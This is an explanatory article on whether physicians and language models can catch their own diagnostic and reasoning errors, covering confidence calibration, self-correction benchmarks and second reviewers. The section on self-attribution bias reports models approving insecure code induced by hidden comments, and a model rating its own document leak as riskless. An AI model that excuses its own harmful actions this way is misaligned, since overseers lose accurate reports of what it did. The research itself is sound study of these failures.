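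Researchers can remove a model's memory of its first answer, which makes it easier than with physicians to separate the effect of a second attempt from the effect of reviewing the first. They can have the model answer the same question again from scratch, or show it the first answer without the reasoning. Physicians in Bern saw the case again about a minute after diagnosing it and could hardly have forgotten what they wrote. Tiredness or a shortage of time may also have lowered some physicians' final scores, as they may have in Dublin.

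Nori and colleagues estimate that the computing for an o3 diagnosis costs about 15 cents. At that price, a hospital could afford a model review that fixes only one error in several hundred cases, as long as it corrects more answers than it spoils. Deliberate reflection takes a physician's time, so its benefit would have to be much larger to make it worth doing in every case.

The *Science* comparison tested physicians and models on the same cases, but only the models had a challenger. A direct test of self-review would have both groups diagnose those cases in their own words. Half of each group would then follow the same review procedure, the other half would take an unguided second look, and researchers would record every change. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will instead evaluate the complete system. Patients will receive their usual care and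 also talk to MAI-DxO, and specialists will compare its conclusions with those of the physicians.

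## Can physicians and models tell which of their answers are wrong?

Physicians and models can identify their wrong answers to some extent, but rarely well enough to choose which answers to review based on their confidence alone. Both often report nearly as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and models' ability to distinguish the two varies widely from task to task.

If reviewers could reliably tell which answers were wrong, they could leave the others alone. In Zhang's reading test, Llama 3.1 70B lost about a point by reviewing every answer. It would have gained almost four points if it had revised only the wrong answers that it corrected.

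### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the chance of being right. A physician who is 70% sure of each of 100 diagnoses is well calibrated if about 70 of them are right. Discrimination means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A simple measure is average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones.

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right: 480 of the 500 easier questions and 320 of the 500 harder ones. They differ only in the confidence they report.

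| | Confidence, easier questions | Confidence, harder questions | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| **Model B** | 96% | 64% | 80% | 16 points |
| **Model C** | 76% | 44% | 60% | 16 points |

Model A is calibrated because it reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Model C understates its accuracy by 20 percentage points throughout, but its confidence is as useful for identifying wrong answers as Model B's.

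Choosing which answers to review depends on discrimination. The reviewer in the first section recovers 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, so reviewing all 1,000 answers gains nothing. Reviewing only the 500 in which Model B or C has less confidence would fix 36 and spoil 16, a gain of 20 right answers. The same break-even condition applies, but with the accuracy of the reviewed answers, 64%, in place of the overall 80%. In practice the gain might be smaller, because doubtful answers may also be harder to fix.

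Calibration matters more for deciding what to do with an answer. A physician who is 95% sure of a diagnosis may start treatment without another test, which is a mistake if diagnoses made with that much confidence are right only 70% of the time.

### Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses

In an experiment published in 2013, 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as they went. They were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

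*Bold and Wrong*, an article from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, reports that physicians wanted reference materials more often for harder cases but generally did not seek more tests or consultations for them. The more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests.

Four cases are very few, and almost everyone got the harder two wrong, so those two provide little evidence of whether physicians can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The choice of cases may also have exaggerated the overconfidence, since cases that mislead nearly every physician will make physicians look too sure of themselves. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, raised this objection to earlier research and tried to avoid the problem by using more cases and making them more realistic.

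In one study, 52 physicians in France were given 60 descriptions of patients with sudden headaches. Half the descriptions included at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck, that calls for investigation within 24 hours under official guidelines. The physicians classed each case as urgent or not and marked their confidence on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). They were right 78.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 87.5%, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident. Their confidence was typically only four points higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

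Typically, about 58% of physicians correctly classified a case with a single warning sign, compared with about 87% for a case with none or several. Their average confidence was about the same for all three kinds of case.

The most dangerous error in this task is to class an urgent case as non-urgent. Physicians did this in about eight of the 30 urgent cases, with an average confidence of 84%, compared with 88% when they correctly classed a case as non-urgent. With averages this close, the ratings probably overlap heavily, so a hospital that rechecked only the less confident "non-urgent" decisions would miss many of the errors. Lakhlifi and colleagues point out that high overall accuracy and confidence left little room on the scale for a larger gap. They also found that the most overconfident physicians' ratings distinguished least well between right and wrong answers, so selective review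 would work worst for these physicians, who most need it.

Wanting help is another possible sign of doubt. In the experiment reported in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the cases where they wanted help would have been little better than reviewing about two-thirds of all cases at random. This may help explain why the Hamilton residents, who chose which diagnoses to revise, didn't revise most of their errors.

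*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, found that physicians at every level of experience were more often right when they were more confident. When they were highly confident, their accuracy was between 76% and 80%, regardless of experience.

The results of a recent experiment on interpreting medical tests are not as bad as they first look. In a typical problem of this kind, a rapid test detects 80% of infected people and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If only five people in 10,000 are infected, someone who tests positive has a 2% chance of being infected, because false positives far outnumber true ones. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students,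 who rated their certainty from 0 to 4. The ratings were added for right answers and subtracted for wrong ones. The average score was −0.55 for physicians and −0.83 for students, which Hefter and colleagues take as a sign of confidently held misconceptions.

But scores also turn negative when people are usually wrong and not very sure. On the hardest problem, 93% of the answers were wrong and the average score was −1.29, so average certainty in the wrong answers must have been between about 1.4 and 1.7 out of 4. Most people who got it wrong therefore had some doubt, and checking any answer rated below 2 might have caught many of the errors.

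In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. They found that confidence often did not match accuracy, with overconfidence in some studies and underconfidence in others. Experienced clinicians were not consistently better calibrated, though they seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence. The review did not grade the quality of the studies.

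Aiyer and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy diverge because they have partly different causes. Accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. This fits an old experiment by Oskamp, described in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, in which clinicians received details about a single patient in several stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. The checklists in the Berlin experiment also made students more confident, even when the right diagnosis was not on the list.

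Physicians also have to judge their overall ability, for instance when deciding what to study. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared physicians' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam or a supervisor's rating. Of 20 comparisons, seven showed a positive relationship, and the other 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship. In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms used in evidence-based medicine. Their explanations were rarely as good as they had predicted, and never better.

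Several of the studies found that the least skilled physicians and the most confident ones judged themselves least accurately. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, suggests this is because judging a diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making it. However, Davis and colleagues describe the evidence as low-quality, and physicians who overrate their general ability might still know which individual diagnoses they are least sure about.

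### Models' stated confidence

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number along with its answer. Early work was fairly hopeful, including a 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. But in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Maxime Griot and colleagues argued that language models lack the metacognition (the ability to assess one's own thinking) needed for reliable medical reasoning.

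*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) disputes this. When a medical model had to choose between diagnoses, it was right 93.5% of the time and its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by about 15 points. But its discrimination was good. A randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This resembles Model C in the example above. The model's confidence was not reliable in every condition, and in a comparison of several GPT models, the newer or stronger ones did not necessarily discriminate better.

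Results are much worse on a task designed to mislead. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Random matching would be right a third of the time. A positive correlation in the table means a model reported more confidence when it was right.

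| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | about 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | about 0 |

The first two columns of figures come from the basic version of the task, while the correlations combine four versions. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles Model A: its average confidence almost equals its accuracy, but its confidence in individual answers doesn't indicate which ones are right. For the three models with negative correlations, sending the least confident answers to a human reviewer would have caught fewer errors than sending randomly chosen answers.

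Lee used the same three texts in more than 1,000 sessions, so the correlations may depend heavily on those texts and the false clue in one of them. They show that a model can be more confident when it is less accurate, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions. The medical benchmark varied the quality of the evidence, which gave the model a visible reason to be less confident in some cases. That probably explains some of the difference between the two results.

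Older models judged their own accuracy poorly on some practical medical tasks. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that when models explained radiology reports to patients, their stated certainty was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.12. They presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence, ranging from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for a version of Grok.

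*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* reports that in one test on images of breast tissue, models got only about half the answers right, with an average confidence of 67.6. They were no more confident when right than when wrong, which is unsurprising because they were doing no better than guessing, and a model that is guessing has no basis for being more confident in its correct answers. But they were poorly calibrated, since a model guessing between two options should report about 50% confidence.

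There is less evidence on agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Lee cites 2026 work by Jean Kaddour and colleagues that extends the overconfidence finding to agents. An agent's confidence could matter more than a chatbot's because it may affect whether the agent checks its work before taking the next step.

### Predicting whether a revision will help

Even when a model correctly flags an answer as doubtful, revising it may not help, because the second answer may be wrong too. Zhang therefore tried to predict the effect of revision. A small statistical program, called a gate, determined whether the model should revise its first answer, based on measures of the model's confidence, details of how it had generated the answer, and whether the answer was in the expected format. The researchers trained the gate on questions where they knew whether revision had helped or harmed.

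| Model and task | Keep first answer | Always revise | Revise when the gate says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading comprehension | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| A 7B relative of DeepSeek-R1, causal inference | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causal inference | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

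In the first row, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5's score by more than eight points, while revising only selected answers raised it by five. In the second row, almost all the gain came from revision, and the gate added just 0.6 points. In the last row, the gate blocked revisions that would have helped, which eliminated a gain of 27.6 points.

Zhang also chose one of the three policies for each combination of model and task, but in 10 of 82 combinations the chosen policy did worse than keeping every first answer. Compared with revising every answer, the typical potential reduction in generated text was more than half on reading comprehension but only 2% on causal inference.

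Zhang describes the results for gates as exploratory. For some results, the surviving records do not show that the questions used to build a gate were separate from those used to score it. Any overlap would make the gate look more accurate than it was. Building a gate also requires questions with known answers, and nobody has tested whether a gate that works for one model or task would work for another.

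### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

To correct a mistake deliberately, a reviewer has to notice that the answer is wrong, find the faulty step and fix it. A model may fail at any of these, and a recovery rate doesn't show which one.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues made an early attempt to separate finding errors from correcting them. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. For most tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five models then had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

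When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five tasks, so locating the mistake seemed to be the main obstacle. More thorough checking did not simply solve this, because the models raised more false alarms about solutions with no mistake as the checks went from one verdict on the whole solution to written reasoning about each step. All five models tested are now old, and four of them were checking another model's work rather than their own.

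*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested the same steps on models' own errors, using 500 of the more complex grade-school math problems. For each problem a model got wrong, the researcher asked it in separate tests to judge its solution, to correct it, and to correct it after seeing where it had said the error was.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
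| Judged wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Corrected | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Corrected with the model's own location | 27% | 15% | 13% |

Claude identified only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. The correction prompt included an instruction to check each step, so Claude probably re-solved some of the problems and reached the right answer without first identifying the old one as wrong. GPT-3.5, by contrast, identified most of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected few of them.

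The locations made GPT-3.5 and Claude worse at correcting errors, whereas the true locations in the 2023 experiment had helped. A model that looks in the wrong place may well leave the real error uncorrected. According to the paper, the locations hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with them and five without.

DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors. It made only 30 errors, so this could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of the other two. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are also several generations old, so even a real pattern among these three might not hold for current models.

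Another weakness of the test of noticing is that it used only wrong answers. A model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to judge answers wrong whether or not they are. The gap between what Claude noticed and what it corrected is harder to attribute to chance, since the two confidence intervals don't overlap. If Claude had revised only the answers it judged wrong, it could have fixed at most 15 of its 148 errors, whereas trying to correct all of them fixed 43. But without an answer key, Claude would also have had to try correcting its 352 right answers, and the experiment did not measure how many of those it would have made wrong.

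## Why does a reviewer miss its own errors?

Physicians probably miss most of their own errors because they lack relevant knowledge, although bias also causes errors when a case resembles one they have just seen. Language models often leave an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. This gap is large when researchers plant the errors, but it explains a smaller and less certain share of the mistakes models make on their own.

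### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Suppose a physician diagnoses inflammatory bowel disease in a patient who has coeliac disease, reviews the case and keeps the diagnosis. The physician may not know which findings distinguish the two diseases, or may know them but fail to apply them after settling on an answer.

If a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize an error, even a careful second look will miss it without new information, such as a test result, a colleague's suggestion or further training. A reviewer who has the knowledge but didn't use it should need only a change of viewpoint. For a physician, that might mean a warning about bias or seeing the same diagnosis under another physician's name. The same predictions apply to models, where they are easier to test because researchers can change who appears to have written an answer without changing its wording.

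One error can have both causes. A physician may need a particular piece of knowledge in order to resist a tempting wrong answer.

### Do biases cause most diagnostic errors?

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician who helped write the 2011 proposal for diagnostic checklists, has long argued that biases cause many errors. *Clarifying the muddle*, a classification of biases in medicine, lists his papers among many that treat bias as a primary cause of medical error. The argument starts by distinguishing fast thinking, which matches a patient to a remembered pattern with little conscious effort, from slow thinking, which works through the evidence step by step.

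Fast thinking usually works, but *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how it can fail. A patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes has a painful, warm, red leg, which fits the pattern of a skin infection. A careful history would reveal recent surgery, a period of immobility and use of an oral contraceptive, all risk factors for a clot in a deep vein. Most physicians know these risk factors, so one who misses the clot probably failed to use that knowledge.

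Croskerry proposes overriding the fast answer with a deliberate rule. Hartigan and colleagues say this requires the physician to know the common biases, detect when one is at work, decide to intervene and apply the right strategy. Detection may be the hardest step because biases operate unconsciously.

Reviews of past errors seem to support Croskerry. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals that attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. Physicians still learn this view in training. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lecture for first-year emergency residents, attributes medical errors largely to "errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge".

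Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University, Mamede, Schmidt and others accept that biases exist but doubt that they cause most errors, and consider missing knowledge a significant cause. In trials by Norman and Sherbino, neither slowing down nor learning to recognise biases improved accuracy, though both should have helped if fast thinking were the main problem. Reflection on complex cases has helped residents but not students, as one would expect if it works only for people who know enough to use it.

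Slow thinking also produces errors. Hartigan and colleagues note that a physician who deliberates may abandon a sound judgement to defer to a senior colleague, or may follow the probabilities and miss a rare disease.

Norman's side also objects that reviews of past errors show what went wrong but not why. In one of the 100 cases, a physician diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient with a high white cell count. The count was stable, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder called myelodysplastic syndrome. The investigators concluded that the physician had given the high count too much weight. But Mamede and colleagues point out that a physician may have heard of the syndrome without knowing that it can appear this way, which would leave the same record.

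*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether physicians can identify biases in a record at all. Thirty-seven physicians received eight accounts of how a colleague had worked through a case, with a list of biases to look for. The physicians, recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, should have been good at this. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

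In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, participants reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This undermines the 3% figure, because the investigators in that study knew that every case they read was an error, but it doesn't show that biases are rare or harmless. Part of the disagreement may come from overlapping labels. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that experiments often can't separate anchoring (giving too much weight to an early piece of information) from confirmation bias (favouring evidence for a diagnosis already in mind). Both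 leave the physician holding on to a first impression. Martínez and Martínez still think biases cause errors more often than gaps in knowledge do, but they think the two biases need different remedies. A physician who can't tell which bias is at work would have trouble choosing a remedy.

### Teaching what separates look-alike diseases

Experiments can avoid the problem of hindsight by inducing a bias and varying what physicians know. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment with 91 second-year internal medicine residents in eight Brazilian hospitals.

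First, each resident spent two hours on cases from one of two groups of diseases, those that cause long-lasting diarrhoea or those that cause jaundice. They used deliberate reflection on every case and picked out the "discriminating features", findings strongly associated with only one of the possible diagnoses. They then compared their answers with tables drawn up by four experts and underlined the features they had missed.

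A week later, the residents judged how likely the diagnoses given for several cases were to be correct. For each resident, one of these cases was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or acute viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. Then, in what looked like a separate study, everyone diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all had other diagnoses. A resident who had just seen hepatitis would be tempted to diagnose it again.

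The table sorts the scores, out of 1, by whether residents had trained on the diseases they were now diagnosing. (Mamede and colleagues instead sort them by whether residents had trained on the group that contained the planted disease.)

| | Trained on these diseases | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Had just seen a look-alike** | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| **Had not seen a look-alike** | 0.41 | 0.36 |

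The look-alike lowered accuracy only among residents who had not trained on those diseases. Those residents also gave the planted diagnosis twice as often as residents who had trained on them. The 16-percentage-point difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 5 to 27), but the five-point difference in the second row could be.

Both groups practised the same procedure for the same length of time, so any general improvement in reasoning should have helped both. The protection must have come from what they had learned about particular diseases. This result fits neither side of the dispute perfectly, because bias did make untrained residents less accurate, but knowledge of the diseases removed that bias without any warning about it.

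The Rotterdam experiment in *Specific Disease Knowledge* measured knowledge instead of teaching it. After 62 residents had been through a similar biasing procedure, Mamede and colleagues showed them the name of a disease followed by 24 findings, and gave them up to two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to the disease. They then split the residents in half by accuracy on the discriminating features. Across four look-alike cases, the more knowledgeable half gave the planted diagnosis an average of 0.35 times and the less knowledgeable half 0.97 times.

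The more knowledgeable half of the residents and the less knowledgeable half each spent about 79 seconds on a look-alike case, so the more knowledgeable residents did not resist the bias by thinking for longer. Overall, residents took slightly longer when they had recently seen a similar disease (79 seconds against 76). Something about the cases may have slowed them down, but only some residents knew enough to benefit. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, though, so residents who knew more about these diseases may have differed in other ways.

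Availability bias is also harder to produce than these results suggest. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports a failed attempt to induce it in residents using newly written cases. The researchers suspected that their cases had too many possible diagnoses, which may have made the residents reason more carefully from the start.

### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

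With models, researchers can change where an error appears while keeping the knowledge the same. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models questions with a wrong answer, placing it either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When a user asked for 1 + 1 and added "The answer is 3", one model objected and gave the right answer, but when the same words were in its own reply, it stopped without correcting them.

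None of the 14 was a reasoning model. They answered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with an error planted in the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made in earlier work. Tsui measured the "self-correction blind spot" with this formula:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

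A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a blind spot of 97% on the grade-school problems, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had one of 32% on the harder problems.

Missing knowledge can't explain this blind spot, because the models corrected the same errors when they came from the user. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table compares the average accuracy of each ordinary model and a reasoning version after an error in the model's own reply.

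| Model | No prompt | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about the problem, although it does suggest that something may be wrong. Every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't measure the harm rate.

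Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Developers usually train a model on examples of polished replies, which seldom include a mistake followed by a correction. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that signal a change of mind. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training the smaller Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets cut its blind spot by 76%. The model corrected more errors in mathematics even though more than 98% of these examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new knowledge.

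Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot. Some did slightly better with errors in their own output than with the user's.

Tsui also examined the numbers that two of the smaller models compute internally as they process text. These numbers differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. When Tsui shifted them towards the pattern for a user's error, the models corrected more of the errors in their own replies. The word "Wait" hardly shifted the numbers in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

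The models may have missed their own errors because of where those errors appeared, so the results don't show that the models were protecting their own work. When an error is in the user's message, the model has a new turn in which to respond. When it is in the model's own reply, the answer is already complete, and the most likely continuation may be to end there. Tsui could not vary the error's position separately from its apparent source, and limits the claim to the error's role in the conversation rather than who wrote it.

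The headline figure also comes mostly from planted errors, which the models hadn't made themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's mistakes. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to correct at least that share, because a model may also fail to use its knowledge on a user's error. But while presenting errors as a user's worked well for planted ones, it made no difference for about nine in ten of the models' own mistakes.

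### Relabelling the error

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to rule out the possibility that models miss their errors because nobody asks them to check. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning and correct any mistake it found. In some versions they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. The instruction to audit was the same in every version.

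Chen and colleagues tested whether nine models would correct wrong claims in arithmetic and logic, using 12 combinations of model and task. Another model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In ten combinations, at least one label attributing the claim to an external source made explicit correction significantly more common, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The largest rise was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on logic puzzles. It went from explicitly correcting the claim in none of the problems to doing so in 93% when the claim was labelled as the user's.

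Each combination used only 30 problems, so a rise of 23 percentage points amounts to seven problems. Chen and colleagues also chose problems where the model had failed to challenge the planted claim when it wasn't asked to check, so the results don't show how often models miss errors in ordinary use.

Final answers did not reliably improve. The changes were at most about 17 points, which chance could explain. The models had often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the wrong claim, so the new label mainly changed whether they pointed out the error. That would help only people who read the working to decide whether to trust an answer.

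Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could account for some of the effect. On arithmetic, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 identified the error in 17% of cases with the audit instruction alone. Setting the repeated claim apart with plain brackets or unlabelled tags raised this to between 33% and 40%, and labelling it as memory raised it to 70%. Up to almost half the gain came from marking the claim off as a separate item, without suggesting it came from elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own working, the gain was only seven points and could be chance.

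General warnings worked no better for Qwen2.5 than debiasing prompts have for physicians. Telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate of explicit correction from 17% to 3%, and telling it that its arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate to zero. The model usually redid the calculation correctly but did not name the faulty step. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check the claim but has not learned that it can reject part of its own working.

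In a separate arithmetic test, Qwen2.5 adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when it was planted in the model's own working, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source. Adding one instruction to treat the outside claim as true and not verify it raised the outside-source rate to 70%. How often the model adopts outside claims therefore depends heavily on the prompt's instructions.

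### Models rating their own code

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge the same output more favourably when the conversation presents that output as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models had actually made. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged computer code or other actions for correctness or risk.

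In one test, a model wrote patches (code changes) to fix reported bugs in real software, and rated each patch for correctness. The software's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers asked for the rating in the same reply as the patch, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch.

They scored the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every working patch was rated above every faulty one, and 0.5 means the ratings are no better than guessing.

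| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The model rated its patches higher when they appeared as its own work, and ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would not have changed, and developers could have corrected for the increase by raising the passing threshold.

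The bias can also affect decisions about safety. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in software that led models to write insecure code, then asked the same models whether to approve it. In one set-up, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it was presented as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

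Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the riskiness of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have little trouble correcting a planted error, but they may still judge their own work too generously.

Stating who wrote the code made little difference either. In fresh conversations, the researchers told models that a patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its source. Across the three versions, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Showing another model's patches in the conversation as the rater's own also wasn't enough to produce the bias, at least for code correctness, where AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when the model had written the code itself and the code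 appeared as its earlier output.

A developer who tests a model's ratings on a fixed set of code from other sources could therefore miss the problem. However, the experiments were fairly simple and did not cover long tasks with many steps. The bias also did not appear for every model in every setting.

### How much does each explanation account for?

For physicians, the evidence better supports missing knowledge than bias as the explanation. Warnings about bias and instructions to slow down have mostly failed, while information has helped, both when residents learned it a week earlier and when students found the right diagnosis on a checklist. In the Brazilian experiment, untrained residents scored 0.36 without a look-alike and 0.24 after one. Their score in the biased cases was 0.76 short of a perfect 1, and the planted bias accounts for about 0.12 of that, or roughly a sixth. Because the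 experiment was designed to produce bias, bias could well account for a smaller share of errors in ordinary practice.

Missing knowledge does not explain all of the other five-sixths, which may include biases that nobody planted. Two hours of training raised accuracy on unbiased cases only from 0.36 to 0.41. Physicians also correct some errors without new information. The Hamilton residents must already have had the knowledge to fix the few errors they corrected.

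Why a model misses its own errors depends on whether it has to notice them or repair them. The coding model could separate its working patches from its faulty ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, so it had the knowledge to notice its failures but used less of it when the code appeared as its own. To repair an error, a model must also find the right answer. On the mistakes Tsui collected, which required this, presenting the error as someone else's helped with only about one in ten at best. The models probably failed on most of the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge or ability, although the test can't prove this.

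The comparison between the fields is uneven because none of the physician experiments matched Tsui's. The Brazilian experiment measured the influence of a recent case, not physicians' attachment to their own diagnoses. A matching test would return physicians' own diagnoses to them weeks later, half under their own names and half under a colleague's, and count how many errors they corrected in each group.

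## How much does an independent check add?

A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses, unless both tend to miss the same ones. Pooling several physicians' diagnoses has raised accuracy more than self-review did in most trials. A second language model adds less than its own accuracy would suggest, because models often make the same mistakes. A program that tests an answer directly can catch errors that models tend to miss.

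### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they always miss the same errors, both will miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Write p for the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The share that both miss is

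p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here p² is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from errors that both reviewers tend to miss. At r = 1, the total is p.

The formula also gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches, which is (1 − p)(1 − r). If r is 0.5, this share is half what it would be with uncorrelated errors, whatever the reviewers' accuracy. A reviewer who usually catches 70% of errors would catch only 35% of those a colleague missed.

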